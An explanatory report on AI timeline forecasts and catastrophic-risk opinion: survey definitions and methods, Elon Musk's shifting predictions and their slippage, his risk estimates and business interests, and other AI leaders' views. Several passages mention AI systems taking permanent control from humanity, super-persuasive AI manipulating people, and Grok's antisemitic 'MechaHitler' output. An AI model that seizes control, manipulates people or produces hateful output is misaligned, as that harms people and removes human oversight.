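# Public and expert opinion on catastrophic risk from AI, and Elon Musk's prediction that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030

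## What does it mean for AI to surpass human intelligence, and how is opinion about it measured?

Company heads, researchers, professional forecasters and, through opinion polls, the public have forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human intelligence and may then destroy humanity. The best-known forecast is from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. He expects AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by about 2030 and puts the chance that it ends humanity at 10 to 20%. Surveys of experts and the public cover related questions in different words, and the wording greatly affects what the answers mean. Someone who answers "2030" and someone who answers "2047" may disagree about how fast the technology is moving, or they may have different events in mind. Similarly, a poll in which most people are worried doesn't contradict a survey in which the typical expert puts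 the danger at 5%.

### Five milestones

The single-human threshold is the point at which AI is smarter than any individual human. "Smarter" has to cover more than one skill, though it is unclear how many. Chess programs beat the world's best players long ago, but people did not generally conclude that the programs were smarter than humans.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but definitions differ on which humans and which work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of intelligence, excluding physical skills, and weights them equally, with AGI defined as a score of 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.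 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this definition does not settle whether a system qualifies if it performs only when a person prompts it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), uses a more commercial standard. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part definition that includes robotics. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, criticizes that definition as too strict on robotics and too loose on everything else, since a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote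 office jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the usual milestone in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a weaker definition for one group of respondents, requiring only that machines beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

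ESPAI's other milestone, full automation of labor, is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation, and not just every task, better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put the two milestones about seventy years apart, although the dates ought to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. Respondents may picture manual work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks. Or they may confuse what machines could do with what employers would adopt, although they were instructed in both cases to consider only feasibility. Specialists confuse the two as well. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which the wording of the question rules out.

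The all-humans threshold, the stronger of Musk's two milestones, is the point at which AI exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined.

Suppose a system proves theorems that defeat professional mathematicians but cannot run a household.

| Milestone | Whom the AI must match or beat | Does the theorem prover qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-human threshold | Any individual human | In mathematics, yes; if "smarter" includes everyday competence, no |
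| AGI | Educated adults or skilled professionals, across cognitive work | It depends on the definition and on why the household defeats it |
| HLMI | Human workers, at every task | No, because people do cooking and cleaning for pay |
| Full automation of labor | Human workers, in every occupation | No, because housekeeper is an occupation |
| All-humans threshold | Everyone together | Nobody has an accepted way to tell |

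The definitions in the AGI row differ, so a system can meet some and fail others. A system that does every kind of desk work well but can't handle physical objects could meet the definitions of Hendrycks and colleagues and of LEAP but fail the Metaculus one. A system that forgets within days what it was told would also fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, because memory is one of the ten abilities it covers. A system that can do only mathematics, even perfectly, would score 10 out of 100 on that test.

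How hard a task seems to people is a poor guide to how early machines will learn it. Researchers who answered ESPAI in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to prove publishable theorems, but only 17 to install the wiring in a new house. AI systems have already produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about the limits of quantum computers, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent AI achievements.

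A predicted date for a capability can also refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues separate when a system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into ordinary products and from when productivity or employment later changes visibly. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

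### Why "all humans combined" has no agreed test

Intelligence tests compare individuals. Humanity as a whole has never taken one, and much of what it can do comes from people dividing up work and writing things down. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude the pooled knowledge of all educated adults from their measure. The nearest established concept is superintelligence, which Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe as any mind that far exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. "Humans" there could mean the best individuals or all of them at once. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define a superintelligence more specifically as more capable than large organizations of humans, though even the largest organization includes only a tiny fraction of the world's eight billion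 people.

Checking Musk's forecast requires a proxy, and different proxies give different results. The easiest is the number of copies of an AI system that can run at once. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", the computing power available after allowing for more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply annual growth rates of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for better algorithms, then round the product, 11.25, down to 10. Over a decade, tenfold annual growth is a factor of ten billion, so for every copy that can run today, more copies than there are people could run ten years later. By this proxy, AI that matched one person would almost automatically go on to surpass all people combined. If one copy matched one person and a million copies were running, the count would pass eight billion in just under four years.

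That holds only if the extra computing power is used to run more copies of the same system, and Genewein and colleagues note that better systems may need much more computing power per copy. It also assumes that the intelligence of separate copies adds up. If a system cannot form lasting memories, ten billion copies of it will all have that limitation, and if they all make the same mistake, none of them can correct it.

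Comparing how much cognitive work humans and AI each do in a year would get closer to what people care about, but it is hard to choose a common unit. Machines overtook humanity long ago if the unit is sums computed, while counting hours worked would give almost no credit to a system that drafts a contract in ten seconds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects forecasts of the share of US work hours that generative AI assists. That share can be measured, but a person is still working in each of those hours.

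Comparing the best AI with the best humans in each field would require a list of fields and a contest in each one. AI could win every contest against individuals and still achieve less than a university or an industry. Human performance will also change, and it is hard to say whether the work of a mathematician with an AI assistant should count as human or AI performance. Unless a forecaster picks one of these measures, the prediction that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030 could be true by one measure and false by another.

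### Kinds of harm

Existential risk includes both extinction, in which everyone dies, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control over the future for good. Grace and colleagues combined the two in the main ESPAI questions, which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their figures therefore cannot show how many researchers expect everyone to die. One of these questions covered any future advances in AI, another covered only human inability to control advanced systems, and a third set a limit of 100 years.

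In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP defines a global catastrophe as an event that, within a five-year period, kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. At the present population, that is over 800 million deaths. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, would not have qualified, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives it as a historical example of a catastrophic risk. That paper uses a looser threshold, under which a catastrophe affects, but does not necessarily kill, roughly 10% of humanity, and eventual recovery is possible.

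These categories overlap, but neither contains the other. If AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone, that would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one under LEAP's definition. An AI-designed plague that killed a billion people, after which the survivors rebuilt, would meet LEAP's definition but would not be existential.

LEAP's panelists also forecast a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. That death threshold is about sixteen million times lower than the one for a global catastrophe. The median expert thinks such a disaster is more likely than not by 2050, and readers who see it called an "AI disaster" in a headline could easily mistake it for the global catastrophe.

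### What the numbers mean

Many polls record how concerned people are about a harm, not how likely they think it is. A parent may be more concerned about a 1% chance of losing a child than a 60% chance of rain, so an answer like "very concerned" can't be converted into a percentage. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and they acknowledge that a high rating could mean researchers thought the scenario was likely, terrible, or both.

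When respondents give percentages, the summary depends on which average is used. Suppose ten people put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 80%. The median, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The mean, the total divided by ten, is 16%. The two highest answers make up three-quarters of that total. Without the highest answer, the mean would fall to about 9%, but the median would stay at 5%. Responses to the main ESPAI extinction question had nearly the same averages, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

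The median and the mean are both reasonable summaries. The median describes the typical respondent, and a few extreme answers barely change it. The mean, 16%, is the estimate an outsider would reach if they thought each of the ten respondents equally likely to be right and had no other information. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more, four in ten here, shows the split better than either average.

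To estimate dates, Grace and colleagues obtained three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, and averaged the curves. Their estimate of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 means that the averaged curve reaches 50% in that year, not that half of the researchers expect HLMI by then.

Finally, a forecast may be conditional, meaning it applies only if something else happens. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is not, and put the chance of rapid progress at 25%. The forecaster's unconditional estimate would then be 25% of 10% plus 75% of 2%, or 4%. A newspaper that reported the 10% figure without its condition would overstate that estimate by a factor of 2.5.

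LEAP's date for AGI is conditional in this way. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a median year of 2050. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median year gives a 40% chance by 2050, though only roughly, because the two figures are separate group medians. The unconditional chance reaches 50% only some years later. ESPAI's HLMI dates also assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so they don't account for a world war or a collapse of research funding.

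### Who answers

In a probability sample, a pollster draws people at random from a list that covers the whole population, so that each person has a known chance of selection. The pollster can then calculate the likely size of the error due to chance. In a self-selected sample, people opt in, and no formula corrects for the possibility that the keenest or most worried do so more often. For example, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on building AGI, and the conference group was the most eager to reply.

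The large expert surveys fall somewhere between these two types. For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues wrote to nearly everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They kept the invitation vague about the subject and offered $50. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. They checked for bias and found no large effect, but such checks cannot fully show what the 85% who did not respond think.

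Murphy and colleagues, who built LEAP, chose prominent people and then reweighted the answers so that the panel resembled the invitation list in age, experience, gender and several other traits. Reweighting corrects imbalances in those traits, but not any differences in outlook between people who replied and otherwise similar people who didn't. LEAP's public sample has a similar limit because the institute drew it largely from people who had worked hard on its earlier studies.

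Each project defines "expert" differently. ESPAI's experts are conference authors, who know the technology firsthand but, as Grace and colleagues point out, have no special skill in forecasting. LEAP's 339 experts come from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy. Industry staff see new systems first and have a financial and reputational stake in them. Economists know how slowly factories and offices have adopted earlier inventions, and policy researchers follow what governments might do.

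LEAP has no separate category for safety specialists, who study how advanced AI could go wrong. Murphy and colleagues count them under a broad label for people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on such risks. That label covers about 14% of the original invitation list. A survey's risk figures probably depend on how many safety specialists it includes. ESPAI respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities, either because studying the risk makes people more worried or because worried people choose to study it.

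Superforecasters earn the title by forecasting accurately and need no background in AI. Most of them finished in the top 2% in some year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. LEAP includes 60 of them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. They spend a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public. However, their record comes from political and economic questions whose answers were known fairly soon, and 80,000 Hours doubts that the skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away. LEAP asks the same people near-term and long-term questions, partly to find out whether those who are accurate about the next few years also have distinctive views about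 the more distant future.

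## What exactly has Elon Musk predicted, and how have his dates held up?

Musk makes his forecasts in posts on X, the social network he owns, and in podcasts and conference interviews, usually in a sentence or two. Reporters reword them, sometimes changing the date or the milestone, so the source of each forecast matters.

### The forecasts

His dates were once much later. In 2017 he commented on a study that forecast AI would outperform humans at everything by 2060, and he thought 2030 to 2040 was more likely, according to Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would become "vastly smarter than humans", and The Independent quotes him as saying, "I think that time frame is less than five years from now." In the interview text, reproduced in a forum thread called *Maiden Voyage*, he bases his confidence on working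 with AI at Tesla.

Musk gave dates for both thresholds in March 2024, after the futurist Ray Kurzweil said on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI would match any person by 2029. Musk replied on X that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", and he gave 2029 as the probable date for it to surpass all humans combined. Inquirer Tech's *Elon Musk* (2024) reported the post on 14 March.

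The claim that AI will surpass humanity by 2030 and may then end it appears to come from the opening sentence of Observer (2024), a report of Musk's talk on 19 March 2024 at the Abundance Summit, a Silicon Valley conference. The article quotes Musk as saying "there's some chance it will end humanity" and reports that he agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on a probability of 10 to 20%. But the year 2030 appears only in the reporter's paraphrase, which doesn't make clear whether AI would surpass one human or all of them. Musk gave no deadline for the catastrophe, so his two estimates can't be combined into a 10 to 20% chance that AI ends humanity by 2030.

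Musk explained his reasoning more fully in April 2024 to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norges Bank Investment Management. He said that the hardware dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months. He guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". In five years, he thought, "the total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI" would probably exceed all humans. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI forecasts, quotes the passage alongside Musk's later posts in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026).

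His second forecast was therefore about an amount of computing, and news reports left out that detail. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, wrote that AI would be smarter than every human on earth, which could describe either threshold. PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate* also changed the earlier date, to "next year or by 2026". The forecast also depended on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up with demand, a condition included in Today in the Markets' *Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year* (2024).

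Musk left about 40 months between the two thresholds. Tenfold growth every year would multiply capacity by about 2,200 in that time, so reaching eight billion human equivalents would require about 3.7 million copies of an AI equal to one person to be running at the start. Tenfold growth every nine months would require about 290,000 copies, and tenfold growth every six months about 1,700. Musk mentioned these growth rates in a single sentence, but the slowest requires about 2,000 times as many starting copies as the fastest. The calculation assumes that the intelligence of separate copies can be added up, which is doubtful.

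At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two. It would match all humans combined "probably three years from that point" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*). In a December 2024 post on X, he wrote that AI would surpass "maybe all humans by 2027/2028" and put the probability for 2030 at "~100%". Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025) covers his September 2025 appearance on the All-In podcast but only paraphrases him.

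In an interview on the podcast Moonshots, reported by Fortune in January 2026, Musk was "confident" that AI would surpass all humans by 2030 and expected AGI "this year". He apparently recorded it before New Year, since PYMNTS's *Musk Predicts AI Will Lead to Abundance When AGI Arrives* quotes him as saying "next year in '26". In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he was vaguer about when AI would surpass all humans: "Roughly five years is my guess."

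In a post of 31 August 2026, Musk predicted a different milestone, superhuman performance at anything digital. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) points out that this excludes all physical work. Three weeks later he told the AI researcher François Chollet that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or, at the latest, 2028. Chollet had been writing about the sciences, so Musk may have meant only scientific fields.

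| Forecast made | Milestone | Target date | Stated confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, comment on a study | Better than humans at everything | 2030 to 2040 | Not reported | Mehta |
| July 2020, New York Times | "Vastly smarter than humans" | Before late July 2025 | "I think" | The Independent |
| March 2024, post on X | Single-human threshold | 2025 | "Probably" | Inquirer Tech |
| March 2024, post on X | All-humans threshold | 2029 | "Probably" | Inquirer Tech |
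| March 2024, Abundance Summit | AI surpasses "human intelligence" (reporter's words) | 2030 | "Likely" (reporter's word) | Observer |
| April 2024, Tangen interview | Single-human threshold | End of 2025 | "My guess", "probably" | Marcus |
| April 2024, Tangen interview | All-humans threshold, in computing | April 2029 | "Probably" | Marcus |
| October 2024, Riyadh | Anything a human can do | October 2025 to October 2026 | Not reported | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
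| October 2024, Riyadh | All-humans threshold | October 2028 to October 2029 | "Probably" | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| December 2024, post on X | All-humans threshold | 2027 or 2028 | "Maybe" | Musk's post |
| December 2024, post on X | All-humans threshold | 2030 | "~100%" | Musk's post |
| September 2025, All-In podcast | Single-human threshold | 2026 | "Could" (reporter's word) | Storyboard18 |
| September 2025, All-In podcast | All-humans threshold | 2030 | "Could" (reporter's word) | Storyboard18 |
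| January 2026, Moonshots podcast | AGI | 2026 | "I think" | PYMNTS |
| January 2026, Moonshots podcast | All-humans threshold | 2030 | "Confident" | Fortune |
| January 2026, Davos | Single-human threshold | End of 2026, or later | "Could" (reporter's word) | Mehta |
| July 2026, The Economist | All-humans threshold | About July 2031 | "My guess" | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| August 2026, post on X | Anything digital, at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | No hedge | Free Press Journal |
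| September 2026, post on X | "Beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 | "Maybe" for 2028 | Mehta |

### How far the dates have moved

Slippage is the number of months the target date moved divided by the number of months between the two forecasts. A slippage of 0 means the date held, 1 means it moved one month later for every month that passed, and a negative value means it moved earlier. Where Musk named only a year, the figures below use the end of that year, the reading most generous to him.

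| Threshold | Earlier forecast (target) | Later forecast (target) | Target moved | Time between forecasts | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-human | July 2020 (July 2025) | April 2024 (end of 2025) | 5 months | 44 months | 0.1 |
| Single-human | April 2024 (end of 2025) | January 2026 (end of 2026) | 12 months | 21 months | 0.6 |
| Single-human, if the digital milestone counts | April 2024 (end of 2025) | August 2026 (end of 2027) | 24 months | 29 months | 0.8 |
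| All-humans | March 2024 (end of 2029) | January 2026 (end of 2030) | 12 months | 22 months | 0.5 |
| All-humans | March 2024 (end of 2029) | July 2026 (July 2031) | 19 months | 28 months | 0.7 |
| All-humans | April 2024 (April 2029) | July 2026 (July 2031) | 27 months | 27 months | 1.0 |

Musk's date for the single-human threshold has moved later, but the time remaining has shrunk, from up to five years in 2020 to 21 months in April 2024 and about a year in January 2026. He put the all-humans threshold five years away in April 2024 and still about five years away in July 2026. The slippage for that threshold is lower if measured from his March 2024 post than from the interview a month later. It also depends on how "by 2029" is read. If that meant before 2029 began, the slippage from March 2024 to July 2026 would be 1.1 years per year, rather than 0.7.

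The third row depends on treating "anything digital" as a version of the single-human threshold. Marcus treats it that way and says Musk "quietly" pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. This is only partly fair, because the 2026 version is easier in excluding physical work but harder in requiring superhuman performance at every digital task. A machine can be more intelligent than a person overall and still be worse at some digital tasks.

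Musk several times moved his predicted dates earlier. Between 2017 and 2020 his date became at least five years earlier. Morris notes that Musk had predicted full AGI for 2029 before he switched to the end of 2025. Within a few weeks in spring 2024, his date for AI surpassing all humans moved from sometime in 2029 to April 2029. The Riyadh forecast then allowed for October 2028, and the December post for 2027. In September 2026, Mehta wrote that Musk's timeline kept shrinking, while Marcus wrote that his dates kept getting later. Mehta is right about the years up to 2024 and Marcus about the years since. Mehta also counts the Davos forecast as a move to an earlier date, but its date, the end of 2026, is a year later than the one Musk gave in 2024.

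A slipping date doesn't necessarily mean the forecasting is bad. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has the same chance of happening every year, about 13%. Their median date stays five years away until the event happens, so slippage is exactly 1. But this forecaster would be very unsure about any particular year. In December 2024 they would have put the probability of the event happening by the end of 2030 at about 56%, while Musk put it at "~100%".

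In July 2026 Musk guessed "roughly five years", which taken literally is later than the end of 2030, the date he had called almost certain nineteen months earlier. He may have been rounding rather than changing his mind, because the end of 2030 was then nearly four and a half years away. The main problem is that he has expressed far more confidence than his shifting dates justify.

### Can a missed date be called wrong?

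Musk has never specified a test for his predictions. The deadline he set in 2020 passed in July 2025, the one he set in spring 2024 passed at the end of 2025, and his Riyadh deadline for AI to do "anything that a human can do" passed in October 2026. A defender could argue that AI now outperforms specialists in some fields, including parts of mathematics, and that nobody agreed in advance on what "smarter" meant.

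That defense works only if "smarter" means smarter in some field. Chess programs met that standard decades ago, so the forecast would have been pointless when he made it. If "smarter" means generally more capable, AI missed the 2025 deadlines. GPT-5 scored only 57% in 2025 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares AI with a well-educated adult. Musk set a higher bar, because "any one human" includes the most capable person alive. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website, also concludes that the 2020 forecast failed, because by 2025 AI beat people on many narrow benchmarks but not across arbitrary tasks.

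Marcus also calls the April 2024 forecast a failure, but cites different evidence. In September 2026 he wrote that AI still makes things up and that it had solved approximately none of the ten challenges he had set at the end of 2024. Only exceptional people could meet some of those challenges, so an AI could fail them and still be smarter than most humans, although not smarter than "any one human". AI has also advanced since then, so his September count can't settle the question for the end of 2026. Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars, once on each forecast. Either bet would have forced them to agree on a test, but Marcus says that Musk did not respond.

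Musk's later statements are better evidence. If he had thought AI was already smarter than any individual by the end of 2025, he would have had no reason to predict it for 2026. His Riyadh forecast has the same problem. In August 2026, two months before the deadline, he limited his new forecast to tasks that don't require "shaping atoms", so he evidently did not expect machines to do everything a person can by October. He may have meant only mental work in Riyadh, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports no such limit. Musk also predicted in Riyadh that humanoid robots would outnumber people by 2040. At the time, Tesla's robot, Optimus, still needed human operators.

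Musk's forecasts for the end of 2026 have a few weeks left, and he may already consider them fulfilled. On 22 November he wrote on X that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", in a post reproduced in the blog entry *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026). But it would be unwise to treat this as a considered judgment. He was replying to another user, Liv Boeree, according to *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a news item copied to a forum. On the same day he also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in version 15 of FSD, Tesla's driving software. *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that, in a podcast published on 1 December, he described AI surpassing the combined intelligence of humanity as still to come.

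None of Musk's dates for the all-humans threshold has passed. The earliest is 2027 or 2028, which he gave as a "maybe" in the December 2024 post. Whether any of these forecasts comes true will depend on the measure used. If the measure is "sentient compute", as in the April 2024 interview, the forecast could come true because companies build enough data centers, even if the systems in them can't do what humanity does.

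### His view of the danger

Musk's fear of AI predates these predictions. His 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI traces it to 2012, when Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, listed AI among the greatest threats to society during a tour of a SpaceX facility, according to PYMNTS. In 2014 Musk made the remark about "summoning the demon" that *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits. He also compared AI to nuclear weapons that year, in a post linked in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018). In 2016 he said that AI might come to treat people like house pets, and by 2017 he had called it the "biggest existential threat" to humankind, according to Fortune (2017).

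He gave no probability in these warnings. In a later Fox News interview, quoted in FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*, he said only that the chance of "civilization destruction" was "non-trivial", however small one might think it. Around the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, he spoke both of AI wiping out humanity and of a future in which nobody needs to work and everyone receives a "universal high income" (Fortune, 2023).

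Musk's 10 to 20% figure dates from the Abundance Summit in March 2024. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity* notes that he did not explain how he arrived at it. He presented it as agreement with Hinton, so their estimates are not fully independent. At the summit, the figure was the chance that AI would end humanity, but in Riyadh seven months later it was the chance that AI "goes bad", which could include much milder outcomes. He also said in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great".

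In a July 2026 interview, The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked Musk whether he still believed in a 10 to 20% chance that killer robots would end humanity. He did not repeat the figure and answered with a remark about the long-run fate of the universe. Earlier in the interview he had said only that the risk was "not zero". According to a summary published with the transcript, he maintained the figure, but nothing he says in the quoted exchanges supports that. Minton Beddoes also spoke of 10 to 20% "in 10 years", a deadline Musk had not set in 2024.

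It is hard to tell whether Musk now thinks the risk is lower or has only stopped dwelling on it. He said he had decided to "look on the bright side" because he saw no way to halt AI's momentum, which may be a reason to worry less but isn't evidence that a disaster is less likely. He added that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely result of AI was "incredible abundance for all".

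In the same interview he said humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, and he compared their position with that of chimpanzees. The main questions in the expert surveys count permanent and severe disempowerment together with extinction. If Musk expects the loss of control to be permanent, and if it counts as severe even when people live in comfort, his probability for the combined outcome must be well above 20%. If a comfortable life under machine rule doesn't count, his figure could still be 10 to 20%. He has not said which he means, so that figure can't be compared directly with the survey answers.

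His remarks since then have been mixed. In October 2026 he returned to an old warning that humanity might be only the "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer's main software. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now suggested this could count as success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about safety. Two weeks later he wrote that "super persuasive super intelligences" might "one-shot" many people, possibly including himself. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) notes that he didn't define the term. In the podcast of 1 December he argued that superintelligent systems would have vulnerabilities and that keeping humanity alive could be a safeguard against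 those vulnerabilities.

### His stake in AI

Musk makes these forecasts as a competitor in the industry. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, left in 2018 and later started xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. When he gave the Tangen interview in April 2024, he was seeking billions from investors for xAI at a valuation of up to $18 billion, Morris reported. By the time of the Riyadh conference, xAI was reportedly in talks at a valuation of about $40 billion. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026 and briefly made him the world's first trillionaire, Ingham (2026) reported a month later in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*.

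Investors find shares in an AI company more attractive if they believe that AI will soon surpass humanity or that it will probably bring abundance. Marcus argues that Musk always errs in the direction that raises his stock prices, and that he will continue for as long as journalists repeat his dates without checking his record. Speed has also been a commercial priority for Musk, and Fortune (2025) judged that he had put it ahead of safety at xAI, which launched Grok 4 in the same week that Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler". In August 2026 Musk was still arguing that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not make sense of his reason.

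The usual reply is that he was warning about AI long before he had an AI company to promote. The record supports this as far as his warnings of danger are concerned. He made his 2014 remarks before OpenAI existed, and OpenAI was a nonprofit when he gave it millions. A salesman would also have little reason to say that his product might kill everyone, although such a warning does advertise the product's power. In the Economist interview, Musk said that he had stayed out of AI for a long time and had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He said that this had sped up AI, contrary to his intentions, and that in the end he could either be sad about it or "join the club".

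But he had commercial interests in the subject well before xAI. In 2016 he said people could avoid becoming house pets by connecting their brains to computers, and soon afterwards he announced Neuralink, a company to develop such connections. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him also arguing that humans must merge with machines to overcome an "existential threat". In the 2020 interview he based his forecast on his work at Tesla, which was selling cars on the promise that they would drive themselves. He also named Google's DeepMind as his "top concern".

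Musk's dates may also be too early simply because he is an optimist. He describes himself as "pathologically optimistic", and he has been too early about things that have little to do with AI. He originally expected SpaceX to fly to Mars by 2024, and Tesla's Cybertruck arrived more than two years late. But salesmanship also leads to dates that are too early, and he has had something to sell throughout, so it is impossible to tell the two causes apart from his record.

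The reply about his early warnings applies only to his fear of AI, which came before xAI. He gave the 10 to 20% estimate and his first date for the all-humans threshold in March 2024, after he had founded the company.

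## What do other AI leaders, scientists and critics predict?

Several of Musk's competitors expect AI to match people within about three years, which is as early as his dates. But they usually mean some form of AGI, which is a lower threshold than the intelligence of all humans combined. Opinions outside the companies vary much more on both the timing and the danger.

### Company leaders

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which almost no human could do. In January 2025 he said AI clearly lacked this kind of ability, to invent hypotheses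 and not just prove existing ones. A skeptical forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, points out that he immediately added that AGI was "probably three to five years away". Hassabis says he is "updating nearer and nearer", but his range has narrowed more than it has moved, from 2028 to 2030 then to the second half of 2028 to the second half of 2029 now.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses two milestones. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while "full AGI" can also perform exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. On 25 November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% for minimal AGI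 before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. If he still expects the same gap, full AGI would arrive between about 2030 and 2033. Hassabis's definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, so Legg's comparable dates are probably later than Hassabis's, although his minimal AGI forecast makes them sound earlier.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a 2024 essay he defined it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks for days or weeks and runs in millions of copies. Because this definition includes the number of copies, it is closer than the others to Musk's all-humans threshold. Amodei extrapolates from scaling laws, the observed regularities by which AI improves as developers use more computing power, which have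 held for over a decade. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI is likely if they hold for "only a year or two longer", which would put its arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

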